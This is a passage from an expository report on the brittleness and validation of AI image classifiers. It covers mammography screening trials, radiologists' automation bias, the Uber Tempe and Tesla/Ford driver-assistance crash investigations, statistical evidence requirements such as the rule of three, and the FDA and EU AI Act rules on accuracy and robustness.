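The extra cancers are also hard to interpret. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 may be tumours that a later screening would have found, in which case finding them early could help. Some may have grown too slowly to ever cause harm. Finding such slow-growing tumours also raises the share of cancers found at screening, so that share overstates the benefit.

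AI support has also worked in routine practice. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they did not. They called back 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests with AI and 38.3 without it. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the researchers' statistical adjustments missed. This is less of a worry because the results agree with those of the randomised trial.

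The German software also warned radiologists when they had cleared a mammogram that it rated highly suspicious. It issued 3,959 such warnings. The radiologists accepted 1,077 of them (27%), which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

### Why screening suits image classifiers

Mammograms vary far less than photographs of buses. A trained radiographer positions each breast between two plates and X-rays it from two standard directions, which gives four images per woman. The plates flatten the breast and hold it still. If an image is blurred or badly positioned, the radiographer can take another before the woman leaves. This procedure keeps the viewpoint close to that of the training images, and no other object blocks the view of the breast.

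People in screening programmes are also more alike than patients on a hospital ward. The programmes invite women within a fixed age range, most of whom are well enough to stand at the machine. A ward has patients who can't stand, along with tubes and portable equipment, and a classifier can use these as shortcuts instead of signs of disease.

Eye screening has some of the same advantages, since a retina camera takes a standard view. The Thai clinics show that a standard view isn't enough if the lighting and the time for each patient vary. MASAI had a further advantage because it used one make of mammography machine and one AI product, so its results are little help in predicting what happens when a clinic changes its equipment.

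### When the mammography software changed

In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial classifier on three years of stored mammograms from 55,916 women in a regional UK screening programme. At the threshold set in advance, the classifier would have called back 48.3% of the women they tested it on, while the programme's own readers had called back 5.0%. Adjusting the threshold to local images lowered the classifier's rate to 13.0%.

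An update to the mammography machines' software roughly tripled the classifier's call-back rate, although the classifier had not changed, so the researchers had to set a separate threshold for each software version. With these thresholds, the classifier flagged 277 of the 303 cancers the programme had found at screening and 47 of 138 interval cancers. The researchers used stored images, so no woman was called back by mistake.

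A modest change in scores can have an effect this large. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and the threshold flags the top 5%. If every score rises by 0.6 standard deviations, the same threshold flags about 15%. The women would still be ranked in the same order, so the AUC would not change, and anyone who checked only the AUC would miss the problem.

In a programme organised like MASAI, the same kind of shift would change the readers' workload. If the share of women with the highest score rose from 10% to 30%, the saving in readings would fall from 45% to 35%, which staff would probably notice. A shift in the other direction would be more dangerous, because fewer women would get a second reading and the programme would look more efficient.

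### Do radiologists catch wrong advice?

A human reader protects patients from a classifier's errors only by sometimes disagreeing with it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether radiologists would disagree with wrong ratings. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the researchers said came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

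| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience made hardly any difference when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about twice as often as the others. They still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in one respect, because the radiologists knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. A wrong rating also does not necessarily mean a missed cancer, since neighbouring BI-RADS ratings can lead to similar care.

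These results are compatible with the success in Sweden and Germany. A trial measures how well radiologists and software perform together, so its results include cases in which wrong advice misled someone. If the advice is usually right, radiologists using the software can find more cancers overall than they would alone, and still do worse on the cases that the software gets wrong. A change of equipment that makes wrong advice more common could then remove the benefit, even with the same radiologists.

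### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at 45 mph, so it was then more than 100 metres from her.

KPBS (2019) reported that the car had a camera, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances). The car's software kept changing its classification of what these sensors detected. The following sequence comes from the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

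| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the two above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
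| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The woman was pushing a bicycle, which is an unusual combination, and crossing away from any crosswalk, where the software's designers had not planned for pedestrians, so both the object and its context were unfamiliar. Even with the wrong labels, the car could have braked and avoided the crash if the software had predicted her path correctly, because a car also has to avoid vehicles and bicycles.

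#### Why the changing label mattered

To predict where something is going, software needs at least two sightings of it:

speed = (second position − first position) / time between them

According to *Blind Spot*, an account of the crash, Uber's software restarted its tracking each time it changed an object's label. After a restart it had only one position for the object and no speed, so a walking woman looked stationary. Calculating speed takes two positions. If a pedestrian is 7 metres to the left of a car's path and half a second later is 6.3 metres from it, she is walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second and will reach it in another 4.5 seconds.

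The car had enough time to stop. A car travelling at 45 mph that brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, stops in about 29 metres, so it needs to start braking about 1.4 seconds before it would reach the pedestrian. According to Fortune (2019), Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started to brake more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own claim about a crash it had already studied, so it does not show how the new software would handle a different unusual pedestrian.

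#### Errors of design and supervision

The software had detected an imminent collision by 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the crash, and to leave the response to the person behind the wheel. Hard braking at that moment would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to under 20 mph if it had taken effect at once. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

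Uber's developers made their self-driving software wait for a second before reacting to a sudden danger, because it often detected dangers that weren't there. Software that recognised objects more reliably would not have needed this delay. But the developers could also have handled false alarms differently, for example by making the car brake gently while the software checked again.

The operator was watching a television programme on her phone. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been watching the road. It also blamed Uber, which had cut the crew from two people to one and rarely checked on operators, even though the cars had cameras. People tend to stop paying attention to a system that usually works, much as the radiologists in the mammography experiment came to trust the suggestions they were given.

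### Stopped cars on dark motorways

In 2024, two customer-owned Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary cars while using BlueCruise, which steers, accelerates and brakes on motorways while the driver watches the road without holding the wheel. One hit a Honda at 74.7 mph in San Antonio. The other hit a car at 72.4 mph in Philadelphia and pushed it into another. The crashes killed three people. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) records no braking or steering by the driver or the system before either collision.

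These cases provide less evidence about recognition than the Tempe crash does. The NTSB concluded that the Fords' collision-avoidance systems probably could not handle a stationary vehicle when approaching it at night at motorway speed. That conclusion does not establish whether the software failed to recognise the stopped cars, recognised them too late, or ignored them by design.

Driver-assistance systems in general may ignore stationary objects by design. Radar measures how fast an object is getting closer, and a stopped car, a road sign and a bridge all get closer at the moving car's own speed. A car that braked for every such echo would stop for bridges, so designers often make the software discount stationary echoes until another sensor confirms an obstacle. Stronger precautions against false alarms make the car react later to a real obstacle.

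Human drivers also had trouble avoiding the stopped vehicles. In San Antonio, the driver just ahead of the Ford had to change lanes quickly to avoid the Honda. WTOP News' *Systems that allow drivers to take their hands off the wheel* (2026) reported that another driver told investigators the Honda's tail lights and hazard lights weren't working. However, the NTSB has a picture of the Honda after the crash with a hazard light on. In Philadelphia, a driver swerved around the stopped cars and then lost control.

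The clearest failures were in how the drivers supervised the cars and how Ford's system monitored the drivers. The San Antonio driver was looking at the car's central screen. The Philadelphia driver was impaired, speeding and probably using a phone. Ford's monitoring system reset its warning timer after a brief glance at the road, and it couldn't tell a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in line with the road. Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). Both accounts can be true, because a system can work as its makers intended and still rely too much on the driver.

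NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, found four more frontal collisions in which Fords hit slow or stationary vehicles or other obstacles. Two of the Fords were Mach-Es equipped with BlueCruise.

### Glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes on ordinary streets and motorways, while the driver must be ready to take over. Tesla began to drop radar from its cars in mid-2021, and FSD now uses only cameras to detect the road and other vehicles. To make up for the cameras' limits, Tesla added software that is supposed to detect when they can't see well and warn the driver. This is a form of abstention, as when the Thai system rejects a poor photograph instead of grading it.

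In March 2026, NHTSA finished the first stage of an investigation into whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system adequately warns drivers when its view is impaired. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the collision. Tesla's replies to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

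This is the strongest official evidence of a recognition problem in cars on sale. The cameras could no longer see something, and the software that should have detected this didn't do so in time. At 70 mph a car covers about 63 metres in two seconds, so a driver who gets a late warning has little chance to react, whereas a nurse in a clinic can take another photograph.

Tesla has since updated the warning software. The company concluded from its own analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA then moved the investigation to its next stage, which can lead to a recall. This stage covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

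The investigation was still open in July, when NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). NHTSA asked separately how far away the system can detect an object and how far away it can classify one, in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

The nine crashes in the investigation do not show whether FSD crashes more often in fog than people do, because calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven. NHTSA has asked Tesla how many miles its cars drive in each mode. It also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

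#### Crashes with no established cause

An automated system may be switched on during a crash that it did not cause. In June 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. The driver told police he had been using the self-driving software. Investigators found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*).

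The same caution applies to the most recent cases. In October 2026, a Tesla drove past cones, flares and emergency lights on a closed Californian motorway and hit a parked police car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed this, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more deadly crashes in federal records that list one of Tesla's systems as engaged. Parts of those records are blacked out, and listing a system as engaged does not show what went wrong.

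### What extra sensors and tracking add

A single-image classifier has to name an object from one view. A car gets many views in a row, and it can often avoid an object without knowing what it is. If something straight ahead looks wider in each picture, the car is getting closer to it. For an object of fixed size,

time to collision = time between pictures × first width / (second width − first width)

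If an object grows from 20 to 22 pixels wide in half a second, the car will reach it in 0.5 × 20/2 = 5 seconds at its present speed. This calculation still works if a classifier has mislabelled the object, for example by calling a school bus a harmonica. But the software has to match the object from one picture to the next. Glare can prevent this, and the software cannot do it if it has restarted its track of the object.

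Tracking an object can also correct its label, because the program can combine its answers from many pictures. This helps little if every picture shows the same misleading side of the object.

A second sensor helps most when it fails under different conditions:

chance that both miss = (chance that the camera misses) × (chance that the other sensor misses when the camera does)

Suppose a camera misses half the vehicles ahead in strong glare. A second camera pointing the same way would miss most of the same ones, so the pair might still miss 40%. Radar does not depend on light. If it misses 2% of vehicles whatever the glare, the camera and radar together miss only 1%. Lidar measures distance even in the dark, but it is less help in thick fog, which scatters its laser light.

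In Tempe, all three kinds of sensor were working, but the software failed to use what they had detected. More encouraging evidence comes from Waymo, whose driverless taxis also combine cameras, radar and lidar. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) estimates that these cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The researchers work for Waymo, and the company chooses where its cars drive. The comparison can't separate the effect of the sensors from the effects of the software, the detailed maps or the cautious driving style. It does show that cars can use image recognition on busy streets without a driver ready to correct each mistake.

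## What should be shown before people rely on such a system?

Developers should show how often the system fails for each kind of view, patient and equipment it will be used with, and what it does with images outside those limits. A high average score on a few thousand ordinary cases can't show this, because those cases include almost no rare views. The EU's rule on robustness sets no minimum figure and does not apply yet.

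### How many cases without a failure are enough?

Suppose a classifier has no failures in *n* independent cases. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 cases in a row without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

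Suppose an unusual view occurs in 1% of patients. A test on 3,000 consecutive patients includes only about 30 with that view. Even if the classifier gets all 30 right, it could fail on almost 10% of such views. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for that view takes 3,000 patients who have it, or about 300,000 consecutive patients. Testers can avoid needing so many by collecting the view on purpose, but if they use healthy volunteers lying at an awkward angle, the images may be easier to classify than those of ill patients who can't lie any other way.

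If a failure means a missed disease, only patients with the disease count toward the sample size. In MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, about 0.8% of the women in the AI group had cancer. At that rate, a test would need about 380,000 women to include 3,000 cancers, and 38 million to include 3,000 cancers in a view that occurs in 1% of women.

A single failure raises the requirement from 3,000 cases to about 4,700, and two failures raise it to about 6,300. A good classifier can also fail the test by bad luck. One that fails on average once in 2,000 cases, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a failure.

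The cases must also be independent. Ten photographs of one mole are closer to one case than to ten, because a network that gets the first wrong is likely to get others wrong too. Most medical classifiers make far too many errors to get thousands of cases right in a row, so the rule is more useful for a specific, serious failure, such as missing a completely collapsed lung.

### What each kind of evidence can show

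#### External validation

External validation tests a classifier on data from places that supplied none of its training data. It can reveal that the classifier depends on one hospital's practices, but the result also depends on the patients, views and labels at the new place.

In the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, a convolutional network's average AUC fell from 0.857 at the NIH to 0.824 at Stanford, but rose from 0.829 at the NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi. The two NIH figures differ because each comparison covers only the findings that both sites had in common. Five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, whereas software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports. The NIH test therefore probably marked some correct answers as wrong, and the network probably did not work better in Hanoi than at the NIH.

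The sites also differed in viewing direction. In every Hanoi X-ray the beam entered through the patient's back, as it usually does when someone can stand. At Stanford it entered through the front in about 84% of the images with a known direction. The good result in Hanoi is therefore no evidence of how well the system works for patients X-rayed in bed.

#### Stress tests with controlled changes

In a stress test, the tester changes one thing and keeps the rest the same, for example by photographing the same 300 moles with and without a ruler beside them. This shows whether the ruler changes the model's answers, and it requires no biopsies because the tester only compares the two answers for each mole. If none of the 300 answers changes, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the rate of change is below 1%.

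The test doesn't show how much rulers matter in a clinic, because that depends on how common they are:

added error rate = (share of images with the change) × (extra errors the change causes)

If 20% of photographs contain a ruler and the ruler causes an error in 5% of those, rulers add one percentage point to the error rate. Testers can check only the changes that someone has thought of, and a classifier that handles each change correctly on its own may fail when several occur together.

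#### Results by subgroup and by view

Reporting results separately for each group of patients and each view can expose failures that an average hides, such as the missed collapsed lungs in patients without chest drains. But the groups quickly become small. The 3,000 X-rays from Hanoi included only 18 collapsed lungs, and a network that found all 18 could still miss about 15% of collapsed lungs overall.

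Small groups also produce false alarms. If a developer checks 20 groups and uses the usual 5% standard for a real difference, one group will on average look worse by chance. Developers can reduce this risk by choosing the important groups in advance and collecting enough cases of each. Someone also has to record the view of each image. Chapagai and colleagues had the beam direction for only 202 of the 720 Stanford images, so they could not use the full set to compare results by view.

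#### Prospective trials

A prospective trial applies the system to new patients as they arrive, following a plan fixed beforehand. If the researchers also assign patients at random to care with or without the system, they can measure how well doctors and the system perform together, which none of the other tests shows.

Even a very large trial provides little evidence about rare views. A view that occurs in 1% of women would have occurred in about 530 of the 53,043 women in MASAI's AI group, and those 530 would have had about four cancers. The maker may also have replaced the tested version of the software by the time a trial's results appear.

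#### Monitoring after release

Only monitoring can catch changes that happen later, such as the update to mammography machines in the UK that tripled a classifier's call-back rate. A clinic can detect a change of that size quickly, without knowing any patient's diagnosis. If the software normally flags 5% of patients, it should flag about 10 out of 200, and rarely more than 16. If the rate triples, it will flag about 30.

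Missed disease takes much longer to detect, because a cleared patient usually gets no further tests until symptoms appear or the next screening is due. The total number of flags can also stay steady while detection of individual findings changes greatly. When Chapagai and colleagues moved their vision transformer from the NIH to Stanford, the share of partly collapsed lungs it found rose from 49.5% to 70.0%, but it stopped detecting fluid in the lungs altogether. A clinic should therefore count flags separately for each finding, since changes like these may not show in the total.

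### Stating the limits of use

A developer can reduce the evidence needed by narrowing the uses it claims for the system. The instructions might permit only X-rays of adults, taken with the beam entering from the back, on three named machine models with a given software version. The developer then needs 3,000 test cases for each permitted view but none for views the software rejects. Carmakers similarly list the roads, speeds and weather in which an automated driving system may operate.

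Such limits work best when the software enforces them, because busy staff may not remember a list of exclusions. Image files often record the machine, the beam direction and the patient's age, which a program can check before it runs the classifier. If the record is complete, this check is more dependable than using a detector of unfamiliar images to infer the same facts from the picture. In the Hanoi collection, the files included the age for only 468 of 3,000 patients. A program that enforced an adults-only rule would have to reject the other 2,532 or rely on staff to confirm their ages. A hospital's own files may be more complete, since people who publish medical images often remove personal details.

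The record will also miss some unusual views. If a patient has slumped to one side, for example, the recorded beam direction may be correct even though the body is at an unusual angle to the beam, so a detector of unfamiliar images is still useful as a second check.

Refusing images has drawbacks, as the Thai eye clinics found when the software rejected a fifth of their photographs. Limiting a chest classifier to X-rays taken with the beam entering from the back would exclude 38% of the NIH images and about 84% of the Stanford images with a known direction. Many of the excluded patients would be too ill to stand. A classifier that is right 98% of the time after refusing every difficult patient may be of little use to a ward, so developers should report the share of refused images and the kinds of patient they come from alongside the accuracy on accepted images.

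### Is one external test enough?

The best argument for relying on one good external test is that most hospitals can't do a better one themselves. If a classifier finds around 90% of cases, a hospital needs about 140 patients with the disease to estimate that share to within about five percentage points. If 1% of its patients have the disease, it would have to test about 14,000 people. A clinic that sees 20 patients a day would need nearly three years, and the maker might have changed the software by then.

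Frequent small tests also create false alarms. If 100 hospitals each test a reliable classifier four times a year, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing it, there will be about 20 false failures a year. Some hospitals would switch off a system that was helping their patients. On this view, it is better to fund one large external study with expert labels and to keep the equipment and procedures close to those in the study.

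One reason to test everywhere is that a single hospital is a sample of one. If a classifier works at each of *n* randomly chosen hospitals, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of all hospitals where it would fail is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Hospitals tested, all successful | Share of hospitals where it could still fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

Adding patients from the same hospital does not improve these figures. Developers also tend to work with large, well-equipped hospitals rather than choosing them at random.

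Supporters of local testing can also cite results from Stanford, where thresholds chosen at the NIH failed although the AUC stayed high. Chapagai and colleagues found, for example, that the share of enlarged hearts flagged by a convolutional network fell from 40.9% to 13.6%.

The evidence favours testing thresholds locally, since they failed badly at Stanford and in the UK screening programme, and a hospital can check them with a modest sample. It doesn't favour asking every clinic to repeat a full validation. A single clinic can't measure rare failures, but clinics could pool their labelled cases, recording the view and the machine for each. Clinics also need to repeat the checks whenever the equipment or software changes, because a local test is evidence only about the conditions at the time.

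### Do explanations add assurance?

The strongest reason to want an explanation with each answer is that a doctor has to decide about one patient, while performance figures describe groups. A doctor can't tell from an accuracy of 95% whether the model is wrong about this patient, but a heatmap that highlights the wrong part of the image might suggest that it is. Developers have also used such maps before release to find shortcuts a model had learned. International guidance on trustworthy AI in health care, which Chapagai and colleagues cite, includes explainability among its six guiding principles.

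In tests by Chapagai and colleagues, heatmaps were a worse guide to errors than model confidence. In Hanoi, 50.3% of the convolutional network's flags were wrong in the half whose heatmaps were most concentrated on the chest, compared with 42.1% in the most confident half. At the NIH, choosing flags by their heatmaps slightly raised the share that were wrong, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

Different explanation tools also disagree. For the convolutional network, Chapagai and colleagues found that scores calculated from LIME's maps correlated only 0.06 to 0.45 with those from Grad-CAM and SHAP. A doctor's impression of an answer could therefore depend on which tool the manufacturer chose. The researchers also cite a randomised study in which showing clinicians explanations did not undo the harm done by a biased model.

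When Chapagai and colleagues replaced some of the networks' trained weights with random ones, the heatmaps changed almost completely, which suggests that the maps did depend on what the networks had learned. Such a map can still be a poor warning of a network's errors.

Explanations may be useful for monitoring whole batches of images. At Stanford, the convolutional network's heatmaps were less concentrated on the chest for five of the six findings the researchers could compare, so the maps did change with the hospital. But the transformer's maps shifted in both directions, and a shift did not indicate whether the transformer's answers had become less reliable.

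This evidence gives developers good reason to use explanations to look for shortcuts, but it does little to justify treating them as proof that a particular answer is safe. A trial could change that assessment if doctors who saw the explanations caught more of the classifier's errors than doctors who saw only its answer and confidence, without rejecting more of its correct answers.

### What the US rules require

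The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices, including many image classifiers. It publishes guidance on what companies should submit, but this guidance is not legally binding.

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the broader of its two main documents on AI devices, recommends what an application should contain and how companies should manage risks over a product's whole life. In July 2026, the agency's website still marked the document as a draft and "Not for implementation", a year and a half after its publication. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the B-list, below the A-list of guidance that the agency most wanted to publish that year.

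The second document, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final and deals with changes that a company plans before its product goes on sale. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that once the FDA has authorised a device with such a plan, the company can make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one. Other changes can still require an application.

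A plan of this kind could help with brittleness. For example, a company might arrange in advance to retrain its classifier when a new scanner comes out, test it on a set number of images from that scanner, and release the update only if it passes. Whether this protects patients depends on the test. Suppose an update raises accuracy by one point on the common views, which make up 99% of images, and lowers it by 50 points on a rare view that makes up the rest. Average accuracy still rises:

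0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 ≈ +0.5 points

A company that compares only average results could release an update that makes the system worse on some views or machines. The plan for testing updates should therefore require a separate result for each permitted view and machine.

### What the EU rules require

The EU's AI Act, which EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists as in force, puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include medical devices that use AI and need approval from an outside body. Article 15 covers accuracy and robustness. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must

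- reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle
- come with instructions that state their accuracy and how the developer measured it
- be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings
- resist attempts to manipulate them, with measures against adversarial examples where appropriate.

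The Act thus treats accidents and attacks separately. The third duty seems to cover a photograph that a nurse accidentally takes at a bad angle, and the fourth seems to cover the same photograph taken deliberately by a fraudster.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not define an appropriate level of accuracy or robustness. It leaves the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. Its wording does not clearly rule out a developer reporting only an average accuracy in the instructions, without results for each viewing angle. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also find legal shortcomings in these provisions.

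#### The 2026 delay

As of late 2026, developers do not yet have to comply with Article 15. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed this and the other duties for high-risk systems, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The later date applies to most medical devices that use AI, according to Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*. Until then, these devices still have to meet the EU's existing medical-device laws.

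Many classifiers may escape Article 15 even after that date. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption could discourage improvements, because redesigning an old classifier to cope with more viewing angles might bring it under the full rules.

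The duties themselves may also change for medical devices. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where it can limit the Act's requirements because a product's own safety law gives equal protection. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, a separate proposal would remove medical devices from the direct high-risk duties unless the Commission later applied particular ones to them.

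That proposal is not yet law. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee supported removing duplicate requirements and asked the Commission for rules suited to medical AI, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to the Council of the European Union.

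### A comparison with road vehicles

ISO 21448, a car safety standard published in 2022, covers dangers that arise even though no part has broken, such as a camera system failing to recognise an overturned lorry. It also covers foreseeable misuse, including drivers who stop paying attention. The standard divides situations into safe and hazardous, and into known and unknown, and developers who follow it must search for unknown hazards as well as fix the known ones. Article 15 has no comparable procedure. But under ISO 21448 developers set and justify their own targets, and companies have to follow the standard only if a law or contract requires it.

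Counting miles alone can't settle whether a car meets a strict target. In the US, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars have a lower death rate, more than five times the 56.7 million miles in Waymo's comparison. Most of those miles would be in ordinary conditions, so they would include few overturned lorries. A major software update could also make the earlier miles weaker evidence about the new version.
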